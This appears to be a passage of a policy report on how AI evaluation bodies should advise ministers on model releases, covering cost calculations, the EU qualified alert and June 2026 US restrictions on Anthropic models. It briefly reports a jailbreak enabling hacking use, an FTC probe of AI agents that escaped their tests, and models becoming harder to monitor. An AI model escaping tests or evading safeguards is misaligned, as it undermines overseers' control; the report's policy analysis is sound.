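The first two experiments suggest that a briefing is more likely than no briefing to change what politicians do. The federal officials' results suggest that people weigh options more consistently when they see them together. Neither finding shows whether a minister would choose better after reading a one-page briefing or a hundred-page study.

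The sizes of the effects probably don't carry over to AI. Veterans' bills and tax letters attract little opposition, while a minister considering a delay will also hear from the company, its customers and the security agencies. The problems with arithmetic and precision are more likely to carry over, because they appeared in several groups and come from how people read numbers.

Evaluation bodies could run the missing experiment. They could invent several releases for which the figures clearly favour one option, give half the participants a briefing and the other half a study, and give everyone the same time to read. If 50% chose the best option after a briefing and 65% did after a study, the researchers would need about 170 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Toma and Bell sent 1,469 invitations to recruit 191 officials in total, so bodies from several countries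 would probably have to pool their participants.

### What each format is worth before the release date

Until someone runs that experiment, staff can calculate the value of information, which is how much a finding is expected to improve the outcome by changing the decision. In the earlier release example, suppose the probability *p* that the model gives attackers serious uplift is 10%. Releasing it now has an expected cost of $2.0 billion, and giving it to defenders first costs $2.5 billion. Without more evidence, a minister who wants the lowest average cost releases it now.

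Now suppose a six-week study is right 80% of the time, whether or not the model is dangerous. A one-week briefing detects 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones. These rates are invented, and a real body would need to estimate them from its own record. If the minister receives a warning, she gives the model to defenders first. Otherwise she releases it.

| What happens | Chance with the study | Chance with the briefing | Cost |
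|---|---|---|---|
| Serious uplift, and a warning | 8% | 6% | $7 billion |
| Serious uplift, but no warning | 2% | 4% | $20 billion |
| No serious uplift, but a warning | 18% | 18% | $2 billion |
| No serious uplift, and no warning | 72% | 72% | $0 |

The expected costs, in billions of dollars, are

$$\text{Study: } 0.08\times7+0.02\times20+0.18\times2=1.32$$

$$\text{Briefing: } 0.06\times7+0.04\times20+0.18\times2=1.58$$

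The study reduces the $2.0 billion cost of releasing now by $680 million, and the briefing reduces it by $420 million. If the staff can finish either one before the planned release date, the study is better by $260 million, which is far more than ten people's pay for six weeks.

The minister is right to act on the findings in each case. A warning raises *p* to 8/26, or 31%, if it comes from the study and to 25% if it comes from the briefing, both above the break-even point of 13%. Without a warning, *p* falls to 3% after the study and 5% after the briefing, both below that point.

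#### Why accuracy matters more than length

The study wins only because it is more accurate. Let *s* be the share of dangerous models that staff detect and *f* the share of harmless models that cause a false alarm. Each detection saves $13 billion in the 10% of cases where the model is dangerous, and each false alarm costs $2 billion in the other 90%. The gain is therefore

$$1.3s-1.8f$$

A study that was right only 70% of the time would gain $0.37 billion, less than the briefing. If staff could cut the briefing's false alarm rate from 20% to 5%, its gain would rise to $0.69 billion, slightly more than the original study's. Spending a day checking a warning before it goes to the minister may therefore be worth more than another five weeks of analysis.

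The minister also has to use the finding, and she may not read a long study. If she acted on every briefing but ignored four studies in ten, the study's gain would fall to 0.6 × $0.68 billion, or about $0.41 billion, and the briefing would be slightly better.

#### When neither finding could change the choice

If *p* is only 2%, even a warning from the study raises it to 7.5%, and the minister should release the model anyway. The study can change her choice only when *p* starts between about 4% and 38%, and the briefing only when it starts between about 5% and 24%. Outside these ranges, a minister who wants the lowest average cost should decide at once, though she might still want the information for another purpose, such as helping hospitals prepare.

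### When the release has to wait

Now suppose the model is ready and the company agrees to wait for the result. A three-month delay costs $2 billion, or about $150 million for each of the 13 weeks.

| In billions of dollars | Six-week study | One-week briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a better choice | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Cost of waiting | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| Net gain if the release waits | −0.24 | +0.27 |
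| Net gain if the work is done before the release date | +0.68 | +0.42 |

The briefing is now worth waiting for, but the study isn't. The study would be worth waiting for only if it finished within 4.4 weeks, and would beat the briefing only if it finished within 2.7 weeks. Even a study that was never wrong would gain only $1.3 billion, so the minister should not wait more than about eight weeks for such a study.

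This is a strong reason to get access to models early. The same study gains $0.68 billion if staff receive the model six weeks before its release date, but loses $0.24 billion if they receive it on that date and the company has to wait.

#### If waiting changes the harm

The calculation assumes that neither defenders nor criminals have the model while the staff work, and that waiting delays the damage from attacks without changing its size. In practice, waiting could make the damage smaller or larger.

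It would make the damage smaller if approved defenders had the model during the wait. Suppose the benefit of their head start builds up evenly over 13 weeks. If the model is dangerous, each week then prevents 15/13 billion dollars of damage and costs 2/13 billion, for a net saving of $1 billion. After a warning, the weeks already spent count towards the three months, so they cost nothing extra. With the six-week study, the expected cost becomes

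$$0.08\times7+0.18\times2+0.02\times14+0.72\times\frac{12}{13}\approx1.86$$

The third term covers dangerous models that the study misses, which now cost $14 billion instead of $20 billion. The last term is the cost of delaying harmless models for six weeks. The study now gains $0.14 billion instead of losing $0.24 billion.

If criminals had already stolen a copy, waiting would increase the damage. Suppose that, if the model is dangerous, they can do an extra $1 billion of damage each week that defenders lack it. Since *p* is 10%, this adds $0.1 billion a week to the expected cost of waiting.

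| What happens during the wait | Study's net gain | Briefing's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is only postponed | −$0.24 billion | +$0.27 billion |
| Defenders already have the model | +$0.14 billion | +$0.35 billion |
| Criminals have a stolen copy | −$0.84 billion | +$0.17 billion |

The briefing is the better choice in all three cases, but its advantage ranges from about $0.2 billion to $1 billion. Before recommending a briefing or a study, the staff should therefore ask who will have the model during the wait.

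### A rule for choosing

Staff can choose a format by working through four questions in order:

1. Could any result change the decision? If not, they should tell the minister so and let her decide now.
2. Could a study finish before she has to decide? If so, they should write one and put a one-page summary at the front.
3. If it couldn't, is there a first step that she can easily reverse? If so, they should brief her, let her take that step and write the study while it is in force.
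4. If there is no such step, would a study improve the choice by more than the extra weeks of waiting cost? If so, they should ask her to wait. Otherwise they should send a briefing.

Whether a decision can be reversed often matters more than the exact figures. The minister can ask the company to end a head start for defenders at any time, but a general release is hard to undo, especially for an open-weight model, because people can keep the files they have downloaded.

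Higher stakes favour the study. If all the damage figures in the example doubled, giving the model to defenders first would be the better choice without further evidence, at a cost of $3.0 billion. Before the release date, the study would then gain $0.88 billion and the briefing $0.32 billion, so the gap between them would more than double. If the damage figures were half the original ones, the briefing could not change the choice and the study would gain only $0.08 billion.

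The number of realistic options matters because each has to be compared with every other, so two options need one comparison and five need ten. A briefing that gives one drawback for each of five options leaves the minister to make those comparisons herself, and Toma and Bell's results suggest she would make them badly. If there is no time for a study, staff can use the briefing to rule out options that nobody could carry out in time, then compare the remaining two or three in a small table.

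A longer document doesn't guarantee a better comparison, as the Office of Technology Assessment's weaker reports showed. If the staff expect to spend all six weeks on test results, the minister would be better off with the briefing.

| Situation | Format |
|---|---|
| Release in three months, with four realistic options | Study |
| Release on Friday, and the company will limit access to defenders if asked | Briefing now, study during the head start |
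| Release on Friday, and the company will accept only a short delay | Briefing |
| Criminals already have the model | Briefing within days, on how to protect likely targets |
| A question that will come up with every new model, such as how quickly hospitals install security fixes | Study, before the next model arrives |

### When to brief first and study afterwards

Starting with a briefing works well when the minister has to act soon but can change course later. In the release example, suppose the one-week briefing gives a warning. The probability that the model is dangerous is now 25%, so she asks the company to give it to defenders first. The staff then have 13 weeks to do a study without causing further delay.

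Suppose they finish the study after six weeks. If it finds no serious uplift, she can end the head start seven weeks early. The staff can work out in advance what that chance is worth:

1. The study will be reassuring 65% of the time, because 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.65.
2. After a reassuring study, *p* falls to 0.05/0.65, or about 8%. That is below the break-even point, so ending the head start is the better choice.
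3. Ending it seven weeks early saves 7 × 2/13, or $1.08 billion. Over all cases, that is worth 0.65 × 1.08, or about $0.70 billion.
4. In 5% of cases the study is wrong, and seven lost weeks of repairs add 7 × 15/13, or $8.08 billion, of damage. That costs an average of about $0.40 billion.

The follow-up study is therefore worth about $0.30 billion, even though the same study lost money when the release had to wait for it. That estimate depends on the study and the briefing making independent mistakes. If both use the same faulty simulated network, the study may repeat the briefing's error. The staff should give the study to people who did not work on the briefing where they can, and build at least one new test for it.

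At the first briefing, the staff must also tell the minister that a study will follow and agree with her on the date and the result that would make her end the head start. Otherwise the company may reasonably suspect that a temporary limit will become permanent. The defenders also need to know the date so that they can fix the most dangerous flaws first.

If the briefing contains no warning, *p* falls to about 5% and she should release the model. Holding it for another six weeks to complete the study would improve her choice by about $0.17 billion but cost $0.92 billion. If the next model is likely to raise the same question, the staff could still write the study after the release, using real attack figures in place of some of their guesses.

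## Getting advice into the decision and judging its effect

Accurate advice has no effect if it reaches the minister after she has decided, or reaches only people she doesn't listen to. The American centre seems to have had the second problem in June 2026, when its test of one of Anthropic's new models had little influence. Advisers without a vote need other ways to influence a decision, and the founder of an evaluation body can write several of them into its rules.

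### Five ways to reach the decision maker

If the advice has a fixed place in the timetable, the minister does not decide until she has the staff's finding or a deadline has passed. Without the deadline, slow staff could hold up a release by not finishing. In the earlier release example, each week of waiting costs about $150 million, so a two-week slot for advice costs about $300 million if the model is otherwise ready. Ministers also need an exception for emergencies. To discourage them from overusing it, the rule can require them to hear the advice within a few days of acting.

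A right to raise an alarm lets the council warn ministers about dangers that nobody has asked about. A council member might learn that criminals have a stolen copy of one model while the staff are testing another. Ministers will stop listening if alarms come every week, so the council should require several members to agree before it raises one, although this delays the warning. Companies may also share fewer documents with advisers who could use them to raise an alarm.

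Direct access to decision-makers is the fastest way to get advice into a decision. UK AISI's directors used it in November, when they wrote to the prime minister. A private conversation also protects secrets. But an adviser who hopes to be invited back may soften bad news, and nobody else can check whether this happened. Company executives may have the same access and more to gain from using it.

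Publication lets legislators and hospital managers ask the minister about a finding she would rather ignore. But it also gives up secrecy, and members who expect a newspaper to quote them may write more cautiously. The council could publish a month after the decision and leave out flaws that nobody has fixed yet. That would protect the secrets, but the public would learn of the advice too late to affect the decision.

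A duty to respond makes the minister explain herself to her advisers. It can work without publication, which makes it useful for secret findings.

### What a duty to respond should require

A founder could write the duty in four rules:

1. The minister replies in writing within 14 days of her decision. Because the reply comes afterwards, it doesn't delay anything.
2. For each recommendation, she states whether she accepts it, and if not, which estimate or value judgement she disagrees with.
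3. If the advice is secret, the reply can be secret too, but she publishes its date and the number of recommendations she rejected.
4. If she misses the deadline, the council may publish its advice, without any details that would help an attacker.

The fourth rule gives her a reason to meet the deadline. The second rule stops her from replying that she has "noted" the advice, which would teach the staff nothing. A useful reply might read: "I accept that the chance of serious uplift is about 20%. I have allowed the release because a free model with the same skill comes out next week, and your study assumed three months." The staff would then know to watch rival models more closely.

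The duty to reply reduces candour. Officials may ask lawyers to draft every reply, or ask for advice by telephone so that they have nothing to answer. The duty should therefore also cover spoken advice, as recorded in the short note that staff write after each briefing. A council that wants a high acceptance rate may also start recommending only what the minister already plans to do.

### The EU's qualified alert

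The EU's Scientific Panel has a formal right to raise an alarm, called a qualified alert. The European Commission's *Article 90* sets the grounds and the contents, and the European Commission's implementing regulation sets the procedure:

1. **Grounds.** The Panel needs reason to suspect one of two things. Either a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or it meets the AI Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The law presumes the second for any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> basic calculations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).
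2. **Start.** Panel members can begin preparing an alert at any time, without a request from the AI Office.
3. **Evidence.** If at least three members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing with outsiders. To see company documents, members must go through the AI Office with the backing of a third of the Panel.
4. **Text.** The alert gives a contact at the company, the facts, the Panel's reasons and anything else the Panel considers relevant.
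5. **Vote.** A simple majority of all members must approve it, which means 31 of 60.
6. **Decision.** The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or ask the company for changes. If it decides to do none of these, it closes the alert.
7. **Follow-up.** The AI Office must inform the AI Board before it acts. Three Panel members then advise the Commission on the measures.

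The Commission must decide how to respond to an alert, but it may decide to do nothing, and the regulation doesn't require it to explain why. By contrast, if the AI Office refuses a Panel request for company documents, it must give the Panel its reasons. It would make more sense to require reasons in both cases, since an alert concerns a possible danger to the public.

A reluctant official could also delay the decision past the two-week limit by repeatedly asking for more information. The AI Office can ask at any time before it decides, and the alert doesn't count as complete until the Panel supplies the information. Allowing only one such request per alert would prevent repeated delays.

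The voting rule may be harder to meet than it looks, because it requires a majority of all members, so missing the vote has the same effect as voting no. The regulation lets the Panel adopt a silence procedure, under which a failure to object could count as consent, but that would produce the false unanimity that makes some of the AI Board's written decisions hard to interpret.

Outsiders may not learn that an alert exists. The Commission must publish the Panel's opinions and recommendations, except where they would reveal trade secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests, but this requirement does not mention alerts. During the drafting, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with AI risks, proposed publishing each hearing's agenda, minutes and conclusions within two weeks. The final text requires publishing only the conclusions and who took part, and sets no fixed deadline.

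#### Whether the Panel has issued one

There was no public sign of an alert by late November 2026, though a secret one remains possible. The European Commission's page about the Panel, updated on 5 November, mentions none, and neither does the Commission's account of the Panel's meeting on 23 November. The next day, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covered the Panel and the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, also without mentioning an alert.

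*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission planned to rely on the Panel's alerts from August 2025 until its own enforcement powers began a year later. But the Commission did not appoint the Panel until 1 June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten of those 12 months.

Since then the AI Office has had less need of an alert. It can send companies its own formal requests for information, and after the Panel's special meeting in October members could suggest questions to include. An alert would be more useful if the AI Office had overlooked a danger or didn't want to investigate it. Uuk describes an open letter in which three campaign groups ask EU leaders to ensure that the Commission follows up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. If the Commission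 didn't follow up, 31 Panel members could force it to make a decision.

An alert can take eight weeks if Panel members need company documents first. The AI Office has two weeks to process the document request. The company might then take three weeks to answer and the Panel one week to draft and vote, after which the AI Office has another two weeks. By comparison, the US government restricted two models three days after they went on sale.

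### The American restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). That Friday, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone.

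The department eased the order two weeks later. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Anthropic described these partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models after reviewing the national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

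Within three weeks the government had held a model back, given it to defenders first and allowed its general release, the three options in the report's running example. For the first two weeks, defenders had no access either. An adviser with a guaranteed place in the discussion could have suggested starting with defenders and asked Anthropic whether it could block only foreigners. It is not publicly known whether anyone did.

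#### What CAISI tested and who decided

The Commerce Department formally made the decision. But Transformer describes a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the former AI czar David Sacks and several business leaders. Much of what the public knows about this comes from people whom reporters did not name:

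| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Commerce imposed the controls on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June | Public statements by Lutnick and Anthropic |
| CAISI tested the model days before it went offline | Transformer, which reports only that this "seems" to have happened |
| Seven officials weighed in at the start, including Bessent, Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross | A Politico report that Transformer relays |
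| Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials on the following Monday | Transformer, without a named source |
| Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to help reopen access | Transformer, without a named source |

None of the seven people on Politico's list was from CAISI. If "the following Monday" was 15 June, as the order of events suggests, CAISI's director held his meetings three days after the models went offline. CAISI may have delivered its test in time but had nobody present to explain what the result meant.

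#### Competing accounts of the reason

Officials cited national security, but the order was not public when the dispute began. In Reddie's account, a researcher at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that might let attackers use Fable 5 for hacking. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about it. Hoefer writes that another company reported a jailbreak of Mythos, so the two accounts disagree about which model was involved.

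Anthropic called the episode a narrow misunderstanding and said people could get the same behaviour from models that had been on the market for months. A security researcher who had seen the work described it as defensive research and disputed the word "jailbreak". Later reports suggested that officials also feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Hoefer notes that this claim comes from one source, and that Anthropic says the government never raised it.

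Amazon's report probably prompted the order, because several accounts agree that it did and Anthropic disputes only the report's importance, not its existence. The evidence for the Chinese group is much weaker. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that the order cited the risk of a model reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. That fits the claim, but the department may have cited this risk only because the rule it was using requires it to cite one.

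Anthropic argues that Fable 5 gives attackers little uplift. If Amazon's method also works on older models that anybody can use, withdrawing Fable 5 does little to stop them. CAISI could have checked this by trying the method on several models already on sale, which should take days. But it could not have published the result, because White House officials stopped it from publishing assessments that same month, so the dispute could continue even though a test could have settled it.

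The government never had to state its reasons in a form that others could challenge. Hoefer warns that decisions like this one become precedents and can add up to a rule before any public consultation. If the government had been required to respond to CAISI, it would have produced at least one written explanation, even if that explanation stayed secret.

#### The delay to GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, another developer announced that it had shown its next models to the government. At the government's request, it was releasing them first to "a small group of trusted partners", whose identities it had shared with the government. Mondaq does not name the developer, but the date and details fit OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to Transformer, the administration first delayed and then approved that model, and CAISI played only a peripheral role in that decision too.

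The company called the limited release a "short-term step" and expected to release the models more widely in the coming weeks. The government had requested the limit rather than ordered it, so the company could in theory have refused. But the government had just shut down a competitor's models, so it is hard to tell how freely the company agreed. The company also described the step as the best route to a wide release while it helped the administration develop a repeatable process for future models, so it may have wanted predictable rules as much as the government did.

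Officials and the company said less publicly about what the government had seen in the preview than about the timetable. As a result, outsiders cannot tell whether a test result, the recent dispute with Anthropic or caution alone caused the delay.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a new group to coordinate AI policy, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, who runs research at the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. Vice President JD Vance and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government, according to the Hindustan Times.

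The White House has released few details, so this account of the Force's charter relies on press reports. Its remit reportedly covers banks, energy, transport, farming, emergency services, water and biological threats. The Force has 120 days to send Trump and Wiles a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the potential harm from too much regulation. If the 120 days began with the announcement, they end on 1 February 2027.

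That is a lot to cover in four months, far less time than the Office of Technology Assessment usually spent on a single subject. The Force will probably have to rely on existing research, as the UN's panel did in July, so its report may be better at listing risks than at comparing what the government could do about them.

At its first meeting, also in October, the Force commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability" from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, NDTV reported. The Council is a group of experts who advise the president but do not make policy. In this familiar division of labour, the Council assesses the risks, the Force recommends a response and Trump decides. This will work only if the Council finishes before the Force starts writing its recommendations, and the published account of the meeting gives no date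 for the Council's report.

The Force also agreed to develop ways for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The reported charter raises the question of whether the law should require such warnings, but members did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting.

#### Arguments for and against the Force

The best argument for the Force is that its findings go directly to Wiles, who reportedly helped shape the June decisions. Clayton says the president wanted a group to keep the United States ahead in superintelligence and put the interests of the American people first, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. He expects rules to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to how financial regulators manage risk. Bessent, who considers some warnings about AI alarmist, thinks the companies themselves must accept responsibility.

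Critics doubt that the Force will last or that anyone has to obey it. Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind several of the AI bills in Congress, told CNN that it lacks a durable strategy with congressional backing. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or just publicity. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force has no budget and no authority in law.

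Stan also identifies a conflict that could undermine the early warnings. Ferguson's agency is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped from their tests, while Ferguson helps to lead the body that wants those companies to report such incidents. A company that finds a breach may wait for its lawyers before telling a group that includes its investigator. The House bill on CAISI would bar governments from regulating a company on the basis of what it tells the centre, but that protection does not cover what it tells the Force. The Force could send warnings to CAISI's technical staff first and agree with them in advance on what goes to the FTC.

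The press reports name no member from CAISSI, although their lists may be incomplete. If the centre has no seat on the Force, powerful people could again discuss a model's abilities without the people who tested it, as happened in June.

### How to measure whether the advice works

An evaluation body should be able to show that its advice was useful, and it can start by recording three things for every decision.

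The first is when the advice arrived. Staff can record how many days before the decision each finding reached the minister herself, since a report sent to her office may go unread. A body might aim to deliver nine in ten findings at least three days before the decision. Punctuality alone isn't enough, though, since CAISI's test of Anthropic's model could have met that target and still made little difference.

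The staff should also count the written replies and read them for substance. Ten replies that each dispute an estimate are more useful than 30 that thank the council for its work. If the minister keeps rejecting advice because it ignores the cost to small firms, the staff know to include that cost in the next study.

Advice can change the options a minister considers, but the change is easy to miss unless somebody keeps the earlier draft of those options. Suppose the council recommends holding a model back, and the minister instead releases it to defenders after a security check of two firms that the council had warned her about. The check came from the council's advice, but anyone who compares only the recommendation with the decision will conclude that she ignored the council. Comparing the options before and after the advice shows its effect.

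#### Why agreement does not prove influence

A minister may agree with her advisers because they convinced her, but there are other explanations. Both may have reached the same conclusion separately from the same test results, as the FDA and its committees may often do. The advisers may have guessed what she wanted and recommended it. Or a third party, such as a company or a newspaper, may have persuaded them both.

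The minister can help by writing down her provisional choice before she reads the advice. In this invented record of 20 decisions, her final choice matches the advice 17 times:

| | Final choice matched the advice | Final choice differed |
|---|---|---|
| First choice matched the advice | 14 | 1 |
| First choice differed | 3 | 2 |

The decision-maker agreed with the advice 85% of the time, but she would have agreed with it 75% of the time without reading it. She moved towards the advice in three cases and away from it in one. Even those three cases don't prove that the advice influenced her, because a call from a company executive on the same day might have changed her mind. Her written reply can help show whether the advice or the call did.

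The EU's Panel presents the same difficulty. At its October meeting it discussed whether people can still monitor what new models are doing. Uuk relays a later report that the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about frontier models becoming harder to monitor. The Commission credits the Panel with some of its questions but doesn't say which, and the AI Office could easily have thought of the monitoring question itself. If the Panel kept a dated list of its suggestions, readers could compare it with the Commission's requests.

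#### Checking forecasts

Influence is harmful if the advice is wrong, so the body should also check its forecasts. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast *f* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Suppose 20 models come out and two of them turn out to give attackers serious uplift. Three council members had estimated the chance for each model in advance:

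| Estimates | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 10% for every model | 0.09 |
| 30% for every model | 0.13 |
| 50% for the two dangerous models, 5% for the rest | 0.03 |

The first member got the overall rate exactly right but could not tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. The third member could, and a minister needs that ability when deciding about a particular model. Judging a member's skill takes a fairly long record of forecasts, because a 10% forecast about one model is compatible with either outcome.

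Good advice can make a forecast look wrong. If the council predicts attacks on hospitals, the minister delays the release, and no attacks follow, the council may have been mistaken or the delay may have prevented the attacks. The council should therefore state which option each forecast assumes, as in "a 14% chance of a major attack if defenders get the model first". The staff can then score only the forecasts for the option the minister chose. They can also forecast outcomes that the decision is unlikely to affect, such as whether a free model will match GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy network by July 2027.

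To measure influence properly, the body would have to choose at random which decisions get its advice, as Zelizer did when he picked the bills for each legislator's briefing. But withholding a warning about a dangerous model for an experiment would be irresponsible, and there are too few models. The comparison of briefings and studies described earlier needs about 340 decisions, which would take 28 years at 12 models a year. The body could instead experiment with requests it doesn't have the staff to answer in full, such as hospitals asking which defences to buy first. It could pick at random which hospitals get a briefing this month and which get one in the spring, then compare what the two groups have bought by the end of the winter.
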